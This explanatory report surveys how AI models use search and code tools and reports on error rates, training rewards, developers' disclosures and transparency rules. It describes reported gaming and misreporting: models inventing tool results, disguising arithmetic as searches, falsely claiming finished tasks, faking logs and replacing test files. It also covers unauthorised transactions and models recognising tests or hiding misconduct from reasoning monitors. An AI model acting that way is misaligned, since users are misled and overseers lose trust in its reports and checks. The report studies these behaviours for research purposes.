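OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking had an error rate below 1% with browsing in each of five areas, including tax, law and current news. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) repeats figures that the news site Mashable took from OpenAI, which give GPT-5.2 Thinking an average error rate of 10.9% and a lower rate with browsing. They put GPT-5 Thinking at 16.8%, nearly four times the 4.5% from August, which suggests that the prompts, the settings or the measure changed.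 Comparing a score without browsing from one document with a score with browsing from another therefore makes little sense.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a hallucination test based on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The results do not separate answers with browsing from answers without it, and OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use because the test uses especially difficult cases.

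How much tools help also depends on the kind of fact. Without internet access, GPT-5 got 39% of its academic citations wrong, according to a researcher quoted in *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do*, Human Progress' excerpt of a *Nature* article. GPT-4o made about twice as many such errors. A citation is an extreme case of an arbitrary fact because its authors, title, year and journal must all be right. A database search can check all of them.

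Questions with one short answer can be much harder than open-ended prompts. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI found that GPT-5 Thinking without the web was right 55% of the time and wrong 40% of the time. In a long answer, a model can mention only the facts it is likely to get right, but a short question requires one particular fact, which the model has to produce, guess or abstain from giving.

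Accuracy alone is not enough to judge what a tool should fix. The two smaller models in that test, GPT-5 Thinking Mini and o4-mini, were right about equally often, 22% and 24% of the time, but GPT-5 Thinking Mini was wrong on only 26% of the questions and o4-mini on 75%. Kalai and colleagues report that GPT-5 Thinking Mini abstained on 52% of the questions and o4-mini on 1%. A search could correct a wrong answer from o4-mini, but for GPT-5 Thinking Mini it would more often replace an abstention with an answer, which is an improvement only if that answer is right.

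Wei and colleagues found that retrieval can increase wrong answers as well as correct ones. Before training, retrieved documents raised their Llama model's share of correct answers by 5.6 points, but also raised its share of wrong answers slightly, from 53.1% to 54.1%. The model abstained less when it had documents, and some of its additional answers were wrong. Retrieval helped their Qwen model more, raising its share of correct answers by 15.9 points and lowering its share of wrong answers by 14.9 points.

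### What training adds

The same experiments help to separate the effect of documents from the effect of training. With the two-level reward, which treats an abstention as an error, the share of correct answers changed as follows:

| Model | Without documents, before → after | With documents, before → after | Gain from documents, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 32.1% → 36.7% | 37.7% → 52.2% | +5.6 → +15.5 |
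| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 22.7% → 28.6% | 38.6% → 47.9% | +15.9 → +19.3 |

Llama improved by 4.6 points without documents and by 14.5 points with them, so about 10 points of its improvement depended on having the documents and probably came from using them better. For Qwen, the same difference was only about 3 points. These models did not decide when to search.

Search-R1's accuracy depended partly on the training method. With the same search engine, leaving the search results out of the loss raised accuracy by nearly 9 points. In ToolRL, training on reference calls raised accuracy on questions answered with web search by 23 points for the smallest Qwen model, but by only 2 for the largest. Luo and colleagues gained 3.7 points on PopQA, of which 1.5 came from the tools alone.

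In mathematics, the apparent benefit of training depends heavily on the comparison. With Python available, Zeng and colleagues measured the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model at 60.7% on GSM8K before training and 92.3% after it, a rise of nearly 32 points. But the untrained model scored 91.6% without Python. On school mathematics, then, training mostly repaired the damage from offering the tool. (The 60.7% also conflicts with the 87.5% that the same paper's group scores give for the untrained model with Python. The smaller loss would reduce the benefit of training to about 5 points.)

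Training made a much bigger difference on competition problems. The 32-billion-parameter model with Python improved from 23.3% to 56.9% on the 2024 AIME and from 15.0% to 54.7% on the 2025 AIME. These scores do not show whether the model became better at mathematics or at using Python.

SimpleTIR, a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers trained with reinforcement learning to use Python, seems to be better than the ordinary Qwen 2.5 model of the same size at using the tool, but not at mathematics in general. The two models do about equally well on AIME problems without Python, but with it SimpleTIR scores 36.7% and Qwen 13.8%. On school mathematics, SimpleTIR scores about ten points lower than Qwen when neither uses Python, and SimpleTIR with Python only matches Qwen without it. However, these are two separate models rather than one model before and after training, so other differences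 between them may affect the results.

ReTool-32B shows a similar pattern. With Python, its accuracy on AIME rose from 17.6% to 33.2%, while an ordinary Qwen 2.5 model of the same size rose from 16.0% to 21.7% with the same tool. The ReTool figures are less certain because some of the published averages can't result from eight attempts at each problem, given the stated number of problems.

Training can also reduce the harm that a tool does on easy problems. Before the DPO training described in the previous section, which favoured correct attempts with few calls, Python lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on problems that the model solved unaided more than about 80% of the time. After training, it did so only above about 95%. For ReTool-32B, this threshold rose from about 90% to 100%. The interpreter was the same, so the models probably benefited from calling it less often.

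### When a tool does not help

A simple model shows how a working tool can fail to improve accuracy. Let r be the probability that the tool's result contains the information needed for the right answer. Let u be the probability that the model then answers correctly, and s the probability that it answers correctly despite a result without that information. The accuracy after a call is

q = ru + (1 − r)s

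Suppose a model is right 40% of the time from memory, half of its searches find the answer, and it answers correctly 90% of the time when they do. If it falls back on memory after a poor result and is still right 40% of the time, its accuracy with search is 65%. If poor results mislead it and it is right only 10% of the time after them, its accuracy is 50%. If, in addition, only 30% of searches find the answer, its accuracy is 34%, which is lower than without search.

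Poor retrieval lowers r. The model may have written a vague query, or the search engine may not cover the subject. Training can improve the model's queries but not the search engine's coverage.

A false source lowers s because a page with a wrong answer is more misleading than one with no answer. A model that discounted every page would also lose the good results, so it has to compare sources and detect when they conflict with each other or with facts it reliably recalls.

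Python calculates exactly, but a program can still calculate the wrong thing. Suppose a shop takes 15% off a $100 coat and then another 15% off the reduced price. A program that subtracts 30% returns $70, but the right answer is $72.25. Checking that the code ran would not reveal this error, and a model that relies on the interpreter may be less likely to check the result.

A model can also ignore or misread a correct result, which lowers u. In the multiplication from the first section, Python might return 355564060428, and the model might still give the product it had guessed in its reasoning. This happened in the image experiments, where a model zoomed in on the right part of a picture and then misread it. A better tool would make little difference in these cases, but training on the final answer can help.

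Sometimes r is zero because none of the available tools fits the request. Zeng and colleagues used part of the BFCL benchmark to test whether models refrain from calling irrelevant tools. The leading models refrained in 80.2% of cases on average, and open models in 62.5%.

The tool may also fail. OpenAI gave models questions that required browsing, made the browsing tool fail, and measured how often the answers misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. The rate was 61% for o3 and 11% for GPT-5 Thinking in the August 2025 results, and about 9% for both GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking in the December update. In an OpenAI test with no search tool available, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra, with both at their highest reasoning setting.

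## What has been observed in deployed models

Testing a model with a broken browser shows how it behaves after a tool fails, but not how often users get a false account of what it did. Measuring that frequency requires counting cases in real conversations. OpenAI has published such counts for several of its models, from o3 to GPT-5.4.

### Invented actions in o3 and the training of GPT-5

In 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that o3 had claimed to run code when it had not. In the system card for GPT-5, the safety report released with the model, OpenAI acknowledged that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, said it had finished tasks that it hadn't, or made up past experiences. OpenAI added that models can learn such behaviour during reinforcement learning, because an attempt that tricks an imperfect grader earns a high reward.

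OpenAI therefore gave GPT-5 Thinking tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it could not complete them. The tasks came from three settings in which earlier models had often misled users:

- Coding tasks with an obstacle that the model could not remove, such as missing network access.
- Questions that required a tool, such as a web browser, which OpenAI had disabled or made return error codes.
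- Requests with essential content removed, such as a question about an image that was not there.

In the experiments on refusal rewards, models could earn the reward by refusing questions they were able to answer. Using deliberately impossible tasks reduces this risk, because the developer knows in advance that admitting failure is correct. The training still needs enough solvable tasks to keep the model from admitting failure on every task.

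GPT-5 Thinking misled users much less often than o3 in tests of the same three settings:

| Test | o3, deceptive responses | GPT-5 Thinking, deceptive responses |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

The gain was smaller on AbstentionBench, a public set of questions that are unanswerable or lack necessary information. GPT-5 Thinking abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. This may mean the training carried over only partly to situations unlike the training tasks. The two models also differ in other ways, so the reward for admitting failure may not explain all of the improvement on any of these tests.

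OpenAI also ran an automated monitor on the models' reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of real use. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from a near-final version of GPT-5 Thinking. The only category that was more common in GPT-5 Thinking was leaving out citations that the system prompt required, often because there was nothing relevant to cite.

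On an internal set of labelled conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. The share of correct flags can be much lower in ordinary traffic, where deception is rarer. If the monitor catches 84% of deceptive responses but also flags 1% of honest ones, a flag rate of 2.1% would correspond to a true deception rate of about 1.3%, and about half of the flags would be correct. Under the same assumptions, o3's true rate would be about 4.6%, so the monitor's errors would make the improvement look smaller than it was.

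### A count from 1.3 million conversations

A larger OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), gives separate rates for different kinds of misreporting. It analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their Thinking versions.

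The researchers randomly sampled user messages and examined the response to each. They used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying information first. They excluded temporary chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, traffic from the API and the coding product Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. The results therefore describe ordinary ChatGPT use better than professional work with documents or code.

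GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses, with a fixed set of instructions for each of 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. For the kinds that involve misleading the user, the grader could also read the model's reasoning. The table shows the rates most relevant to tool use, per 100,000 responses, along with the researchers' forecasts for GPT-5.4:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
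| Misstating a tool's output or inventing a result | 65.0 | 206.8 | 198.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 35.2 | 1.7 |
| Presenting facts as true against its own reasoning | 267.7 | 322.3 | 127.2 |
| Claiming to have finished a task when it had not | 256.0 | 259.1 | 281.2 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 246.8 | 339.0 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 8.3 | 12.1 |
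| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 17.6 | 22.6 |

GPT-5.4 misstated or invented a tool result in about one response in 480, roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2. Some other forms of dishonesty stayed level or became less common, so the increase was not part of a general decline in honesty.

The third row counts a response only if the model's reasoning indicates that a claim is untrue and the model presents it as true anyway. It excludes ordinary hallucinations, where the reasoning shows no doubt about the false claim. This helps explain why these rates are so much lower than the factual error rates in the previous section.

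### Real calls with a false description

Calculator hacking means using the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had performed a search. For example, a user might ask what 250 euros are worth in dollars today. The model could enter "250 × 1.08" in the browser, get 270, and present this as the result of looking up the current exchange rate. The call happened and the multiplication is correct, but the rate of 1.08 came from memory and may be out of date. (This example is invented. The study defines the behaviour but does not reproduce a conversation.)

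This behaviour is harder to detect than a claim to have run code when the model made no call, because the log shows a valid call to an existing tool. A program that only checks whether the model used the browser would find nothing wrong, and the final answer may even be right. To detect the problem, a reviewer has to compare what the model entered into the browser with what it told the user. The user is misled about the evidence for the answer and may skip a check they would have made had they known the figure came from memory.

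Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues call it a new form of reward hacking, but they do not describe the reward behind it, so their study does not show how training produced it.

### A forecast that was too low by a factor of 21

The forecasts in the table come from a simulation. The researchers took conversations between users and GPT-5.2, removed everything after a chosen user message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next response. They scored these responses with the same graders they later used on GPT-5.4's real conversations. They finalised the forecasts after OpenAI released GPT-5.4, but before looking at the results from its use.

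The method's forecast for misstated or invented tool results was within 5% of the observed rate. For calculator hacking, it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the graders found 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a better estimate.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 write new responses to its own real conversations. The users' questions were the same, so any difference between the simulated and observed rates had to come mainly from the simulation. They estimate that with a perfect simulation environment, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main problem was a difference, since corrected, between their software for generating responses and ChatGPT's.

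Tools are generally hard to simulate because their results depend on things outside the conversation, such as the current state of a website. In a separate experiment on coding tasks, the researchers used another language model to imitate the tools' replies. A judge model then tried to pick the real trajectory from a pair of one real and one simulated. It chose wrongly in 11.6% of cases at first. Once the simulator had access to the original conversation, the code files, past tool results and read-only network services, the judge chose wrongly in 49.5% of cases, which is close to chance.

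The simulation was more useful for discovering calculator hacking than for estimating how common it would be. In a retrospective test, an automated audit of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations found the behaviour, so the same audit could have alerted OpenAI before release.

### Why the rates changed

The rates of misreported tool results count cases per response, including responses without any tool call, so the rise from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 could reflect more frequent tool use rather than less honesty each time a tool was used. If GPT-5.2 had called tools in 10% of its responses and GPT-5.4 in 30%, the rate would have roughly tripled even if both models misreported the same share of their calls.

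Grading errors matter too, because the behaviours are rare. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would add about 10 cases per 100,000, which is nearly GPT-5.2's entire rate of calculator hacking. If this error rate were the same for both models, it would raise both rates equally and could not explain the increase between them. But the grader might make more mistakes with one model than the other, for instance if the two models write their reasoning differently.

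The samples also cover different periods, about seven weeks in December and January for GPT-5.2 and two weeks in March for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues found that rates often changed more from week to week for a single model than from one model to the next, although the largest changes were between models. OpenAI also updated system prompts during these periods. Such changes could explain the 20% rise in facts presented against the model's own reasoning. They are less likely to explain a threefold rise, but the data do not rule this out.

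Even if the model's behaviour really changed, that would not show which reward caused the change. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are separate releases, and their training may have differed in many ways. A better test would be to train two copies of one model with different rewards, have both respond to the same real conversations, and count the misreported tool calls. The simulation method makes such a test possible, but the study does not include one.

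Outside researchers have much less data. Williams and colleagues tried their method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its forecasts for the behaviours that involve misleading users or recognising a test were off by a factor of 2.5 on average when the grader could read the model's reasoning, and 3.1 when it could not. The difference was not statistically significant, so an outside audit could still give rough estimates without access to the reasoning.

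### Newer models in constructed tests

For models released since GPT-5.4, the available figures come from constructed tests and simulations. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra gives newer results for the missing-search-tool test from the previous section. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 77.8% of cases to tell the user that search was unavailable, and Astra failed in 1.6%. When OpenAI gave Astra simulated time limits of four minutes to a year, its failure rate was between 2.5% and 3.3%.

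The gap between the models grew from tenfold to almost fiftyfold after OpenAI slightly updated the test, so the size of the gap seems to depend heavily on the version used. Both versions leave out the standard instructions that OpenAI adds in its own products to prevent this kind of deception. The 77.8% is therefore not an estimate of how often GPT-5.6 Sol misled ChatGPT users about a failed search.

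OpenAI also simulated Astra's use on 54,218 coding tasks from its employees. A monitor found misconduct of low or moderate severity in 13.6% of Astra's responses, compared with 19.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Deception and concealed uncertainty were among the categories that declined. This simulation is closer to real use than a test with a deliberately broken search tool, but the possibility of an evaluation came up in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models.

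A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real conversations. It correctly labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of standard tests, and mislabelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests.

Monitoring real use could also become less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misconduct in its reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes there. Graders rely on this reasoning to detect claims that a model presents as true after indicating in its reasoning that they are false. If the reasoning no longer contains those signs, the measured rate of such claims will fall even if users are misled just as often. Misreported tool results are easier to check independently, because graders can compare them with the log of tool calls.

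## What developers disclose about this training

To explain why a model searches, guesses or misreports a tool call, one needs to know what its developer rewarded. Developers publish part of this information in system cards and technical reports, but they rarely explain how they score an answer given from memory when a search tool was available.

### What the closed developers have said

OpenAI's clearest statement came in April 2025, when it announced o3 and o4-mini. It said it had trained both models through reinforcement learning to use tools and to reason about when to use them. The statement leaves out the reward, so the models could have learned when to search from a reward for correct answers alone, as in Search-R1, or from a separate score for their tool calls.

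In the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI describes "training our models to browse effectively for up-to-date information". OpenAI also aimed to reduce hallucinations when the models rely on their own knowledge, because many API requests come without a browsing tool. The company does not say how training treated attempts in which the model could have searched but answered from memory.

OpenAI is more specific about other feedback in the same card. To reduce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), it scored responses to realistic conversations and used the score as a reward. It also lists signals used to train GPT-5's router, a program that sends each request to a fast model or a slower reasoning model. These include when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. The only reward for tool use in the card's passages on training, hallucinations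 and deception is for admitting that a tool has failed, as described in the previous section. That reward applies after a call goes wrong, so it does not directly encourage the model to call tools.

OpenAI writes in the GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026 that "Our training does penalize cheating and unauthorized actions", but answering a factual question from memory is neither. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI adds that its alignment improvements extend to "our grading during reinforcement learning", without saying what the graders look for.

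OpenAI also describes its data more briefly than before. In a preview card for GPT-5.6, it listed public information from the internet, information from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. In the training section of the Astra card, it mentions only "diverse datasets" and filtering. Outsiders lost little information about tool use, because the longer list didn't include how much of the data contained tool calls.

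OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has a page on "blocker deception". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes a passage saying that the two new models "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. A failed search could be such an obstacle. A change in the rewards might explain the difference, but so might a change in the training tasks or the test.

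Google and Anthropic have described their methods in similarly general terms. In its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5, Google said it had trained its models since Gemini 2.0 to call tools such as Google Search, and that its reinforcement learning used both verifiable rewards and scores from other models. In the Claude 4 system card of May 2025, Anthropic listed its training methods as human feedback, Constitutional AI (training on written principles) and training of character traits. In these descriptions, neither company specifies a reward for deciding to search.

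### What open-weight developers add

Many open-weight developers, who let anyone download their models' weights, also publish long technical reports. Lambert summarises several of these reports in his lecture on tool use. In its report on Kimi K3 (July 2026), Moonshot spends about seven pages on the software in which the model practised and one sentence on the training algorithm, which it says follows the one for Kimi K2.5.

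Moonshot created more than 51 million sandboxes, which are isolated computers where a model can run commands safely. Some contained imitations of Gmail, Notion and Slack, and a single attempt could involve thousands of tool calls. As Moonshot spent more computation on reinforcement learning, scores and the average number of steps per task rose in eight areas. Like the rise in searches during Search-R1's training, the increase in steps does not show whether the extra calls went to the tasks that needed them.

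Nvidia publishes more about what each stage of training contributed. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, it found that mixing many kinds of task left only a few examples of each in a training batch, which weakened the learning signal. The remedy was to train separate expert models and then teach one model to imitate them on its own attempts. The results include BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, and a set of customer-service tasks:

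| Stage | BrowseComp | Customer service (TauBench Telecom) |
|---|---|---|
| After demonstrations | 14.3 | 55.7 |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 31.0 | 82.7 |
| After learning from the experts | 44.4 | 92.9 |
| The expert model itself | 51.0 | 94.0 |

Reinforcement learning more than doubled a large model's BrowseComp score. This is useful evidence, but nearly all BrowseComp questions are hard enough to require searching, so the test doesn't measure whether the model searches only when it needs to.

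Some reports also describe rewards that failed. Zhipu trained GLM-5 to make presentation slides and checked their proportions automatically. The model learned to hide content that ran off the slide, so that the slide still measured 16:9. Zhipu fixed the program that displayed the slides and left the reward unchanged. Nvidia deleted later versions of the code its model was working on and blocked access to GitHub, so that the model couldn't look up the correct solution.

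DeepSeek's report on V3.2 (December 2025) comes closer to addressing when a model should search. About 50,000 of the roughly 85,000 tasks for training agents were search tasks. Language models wrote questions about obscure subjects, and DeepSeek kept those that had a verified answer and that other models had answered incorrectly. It also added prompts from its earlier training on which search had measurably helped. A model that answers such questions from memory will usually be wrong, so this selection favours searching even without a bonus for tool calls. DeepSeek lists the kinds of reward it used, including checks of results, a length penalty and scores from a model that applies written criteria, but doesn't disclose their weights.

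Releasing a model's weights does not guarantee that others can reproduce its training. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the open-source definition. But the introduction mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its national model's weights, data and training code.

### The fullest recipe for training with tools

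The most complete recipe in Lambert's account is TMax (2026), a project he worked on himself. It trains models to complete tasks in a computer terminal, and the researchers have released the code, data and models. The method works as follows:

1. Software combines components into about 14,600 practice tasks, each in its own isolated environment. They range from a single command to workflows of 30 to 60 steps, in equal proportions across levels of difficulty. Some include images, audio or compiled programs.
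2. Each task comes with an automatic check. Some checks require a measured value to pass a threshold, and others test whether two programs behave the same way on many generated inputs.
3. The model attempts the tasks, and only the final outcome earns a reward.
4. A variant of GRPO updates the weights. It ignores tokens to which the training software and the software that generated the attempt assign very different probabilities.
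5. The last layer of the model runs at higher numerical precision, which further reduces this mismatch. Without such fixes, training often collapsed after about 300 steps.

A standard run takes two to three days on eight servers with Nvidia H100 chips, two for training and six for generating attempts. The sandboxes alone cost about $3,150 for one run of the 9-billion-parameter model. That model solved 27.2% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, the best result for an open-weight model with fewer than 10 billion parameters, according to Lambert. The researchers also found attempts that printed fake logs to imitate a working program, and others that replaced the test files with ones that did nothing.

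TMax has no separate penalty for failing to use a tool. It doesn't need one because a model can't rename a file or repair a program from memory, so an attempt without commands normally fails. But a model may answer a factual question correctly by guessing. The academic papers on search agents give complete reward formulas for that problem, but most of their tests used models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

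### How Meta collected comparisons for Llama 3

Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 describes how the company taught the model to use a search engine, a Python interpreter and the calculation service Wolfram Alpha. Meta used human preferences and direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of reinforcement learning.

Because a conversation with tools usually contains several messages from the model, Meta asked its annotators to compare individual messages:

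1. The annotator saw two possible next messages for the same conversation and chose the better one. If both had serious problems, the annotator edited one of them.
2. The chosen or edited message became part of the conversation, which then continued.
3. The annotators could not rank or edit the tool's output.

Annotators gave separate feedback on the tool call and on how the model used the result. They could prefer a sensible search even if the model later misread the page, which they could not do by comparing two finished answers. Meta started with single calls and moved on to conversations and multi-step tasks as the model improved.

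Meta also tried to prevent needless tool calls by adding easy mathematical and factual questions to the training data, with tools available in the prompt but answers that did not use them. These examples teach the model that answering from memory is sometimes right, whereas a general penalty for answering without a tool would discourage it from doing so. The paper does not show how much the examples changed the model's behaviour. Meta reported that it left out rejection sampling, which generates several responses and keeps the best for fine-tuning, because it had not improved results on tool tests.

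### The disclosures side by side

The table below compares what the developers disclose in the passages above. The entries for Kimi K3, Nemotron 3 Ultra, GLM-5 and TMax come from Lambert's summary. A dash means the point is unclear or not covered in those passages. An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part of the training.

| Model | Reinforcement learning with tools | What affected the reward | Penalty for answering from memory | Reward weights | Data | Ablations or similar comparisons |
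|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | No, preference training | Human choices between messages | – | – | Human comparisons and synthetic examples | Rejection sampling |
| o3 (April 2025) | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Claude 4 (May 2025) | – | Human feedback and written principles | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | – | Verifiable checks and model scores | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 Thinking (August 2025) | Yes, with broken tools | Admitting that a task is impossible | – | – | Broad categories | – |
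| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Yes | Results, length and written criteria | – | – | Number of tasks by type | – |
| GLM-5 (2026) | Yes | Proportions of slides | – | – | – | – |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | Yes | Verified results | – | – | – | Scores by stage |
| TMax (2026) | Yes | Final outcome | None | Only one reward | Released in full | – |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Yes | Visible and hidden checks | – | – | Description of environments | Scores by amount of training |
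| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | – | Cheating and unauthorised actions | – | – | "Diverse datasets" | – |

In these passages, which date from 2024 to September 2026, no developer of a leading model confirms penalizing a model for answering from memory. The passages are too incomplete to show that nobody does. For example, OpenAI must have rewarded something when it trained o3 to use tools, but it did not say what.

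### What outsiders can infer from behaviour

How often a deployed model calls a tool is weak evidence of which reward its developer used. If a model searches for nearly every factual question, its developer may have rewarded the searches themselves, but a reward for correct answers alone can have the same effect, as it did for Tang and colleagues. Kim and colleagues used the same kind of reward, and their vision model almost stopped using its tool.

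A bonus for calling a tool and an equal penalty for not calling one can produce identical updates under GRPO, in which case no test of the finished model could distinguish them. A company could therefore truthfully say that it does not penalise answers from memory while giving a bonus for searching that has the same effect.

The instructions in the prompt are another possible cause. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI shows how much they can matter. It tested models in simulated workplaces, with and without a policy that told them when to ask the user for approval. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0% without the policy and 7.4% with it. Astra's fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. The weights were the same in each comparison, so someone who saw only the better result could mistake the effect of an instruction for the effect of training. (OpenAI had also trained Astra to follow this policy,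 so the effect of the instruction itself depends partly on training.)

Outsiders can test the influence of some instructions by sending the same questions through the API with different prompts. They cannot remove every instruction, because OpenAI controls the system messages, which its models prioritize over a developer's messages.

How much a model gains from training also depends on the software around it. Lambert describes an Nvidia experiment that trained the same model on the same coding tasks through two programs for running its tool calls. The model's score rose from 3.8% to 26.4% with an unfamiliar program, and from 34.6% to 35.2% with one it already knew how to use. Most of the larger gain probably came from learning to work with the unfamiliar program.

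Outsiders can still test whether searching improves a model's answers and whether the model reports its tool calls accurately, but they cannot determine from either test what reward produced this behavior.

### What the law requires and what the transparency index found

The European Union's AI Act entitles regulators to more information than the public gets. Since August 2025, it has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, which the European Commission's AI Office can request. The documentation must cover the training methods, the main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. A reward for searching seems to be covered, although the Act does not mention such rewards.

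The Act requires providers to publish only a summary of their training content, so a company can comply without publishing its reward formula. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model poses a systemic risk. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

By one measure, AI companies have recently disclosed less to the public. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators, covering how they build their models, the models themselves and how people use them. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37.

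Part of the decline may be due to the researchers adding new indicators to the index and making several existing ones stricter. But companies also cooperated less. Only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Google and OpenAI were among six companies that earned no points for basic model information, such as size and architecture.

Developers of open-weight models scored higher on average in every area, but DeepSeek, with 32, and Alibaba, with 26, were in the bottom half along with Meta. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses received about five times as many points as the rest for information about how they built their models. Business customers may be in a better position to demand this information.

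These scores describe an earlier generation of models. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) assesses o3, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, among others. The researchers had to prepare the reports themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and DeepSeek. One of the researchers later joined Google. All scores were final before he started there, according to a note in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

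Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) was still reporting this edition's results in October 2026. It adds that companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models tended to score slightly higher. Open companies may be more willing to sign, so this doesn't show that the code made them more open.

### Why developers keep the details private

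In its 2023 GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for leaving out the training method and other details. A competitor who knew which rewards worked could skip many failed experiments. Companies also worry about distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's outputs. OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for GPT-6.2, according to the passages that thezvi quotes.

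Developers can also withhold details for security. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI leaves out some of its defences against prompt injection because attackers could adapt to them. Prompt injections are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or another tool result. The security reason applies less well to a reward for searching, because knowing that a developer gave the model a small bonus for each search would do little to help an attacker make it obey a hidden instruction.

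Competition is a better reason for withholding details, but how strong a reason depends on which details. Lambert's account suggests that building practice environments and keeping training stable take much more effort than writing down a reward. If so, publishing the formula alone would save a competitor little work. Ablation results would be more valuable to competitors, and they are also what researchers need most.

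Wan and colleagues argue for transparency because these companies' influence is growing. Transparency would also help outside researchers. Lambert observes that very little high-quality data for this kind of training is public, and that few laboratories can afford to run the necessary comparisons from scratch. When OpenAI finds that a new model misreports its tool calls more often, outside researchers cannot retrain that model with a different reward to look for the cause.

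Without releasing their data or environments, developers could disclose the relative sizes of the rewards for a correct answer, a wrong answer, an abstention and a tool call. Outsiders could then calculate when searching increases the model's expected reward, provided they also knew whether the training algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does.
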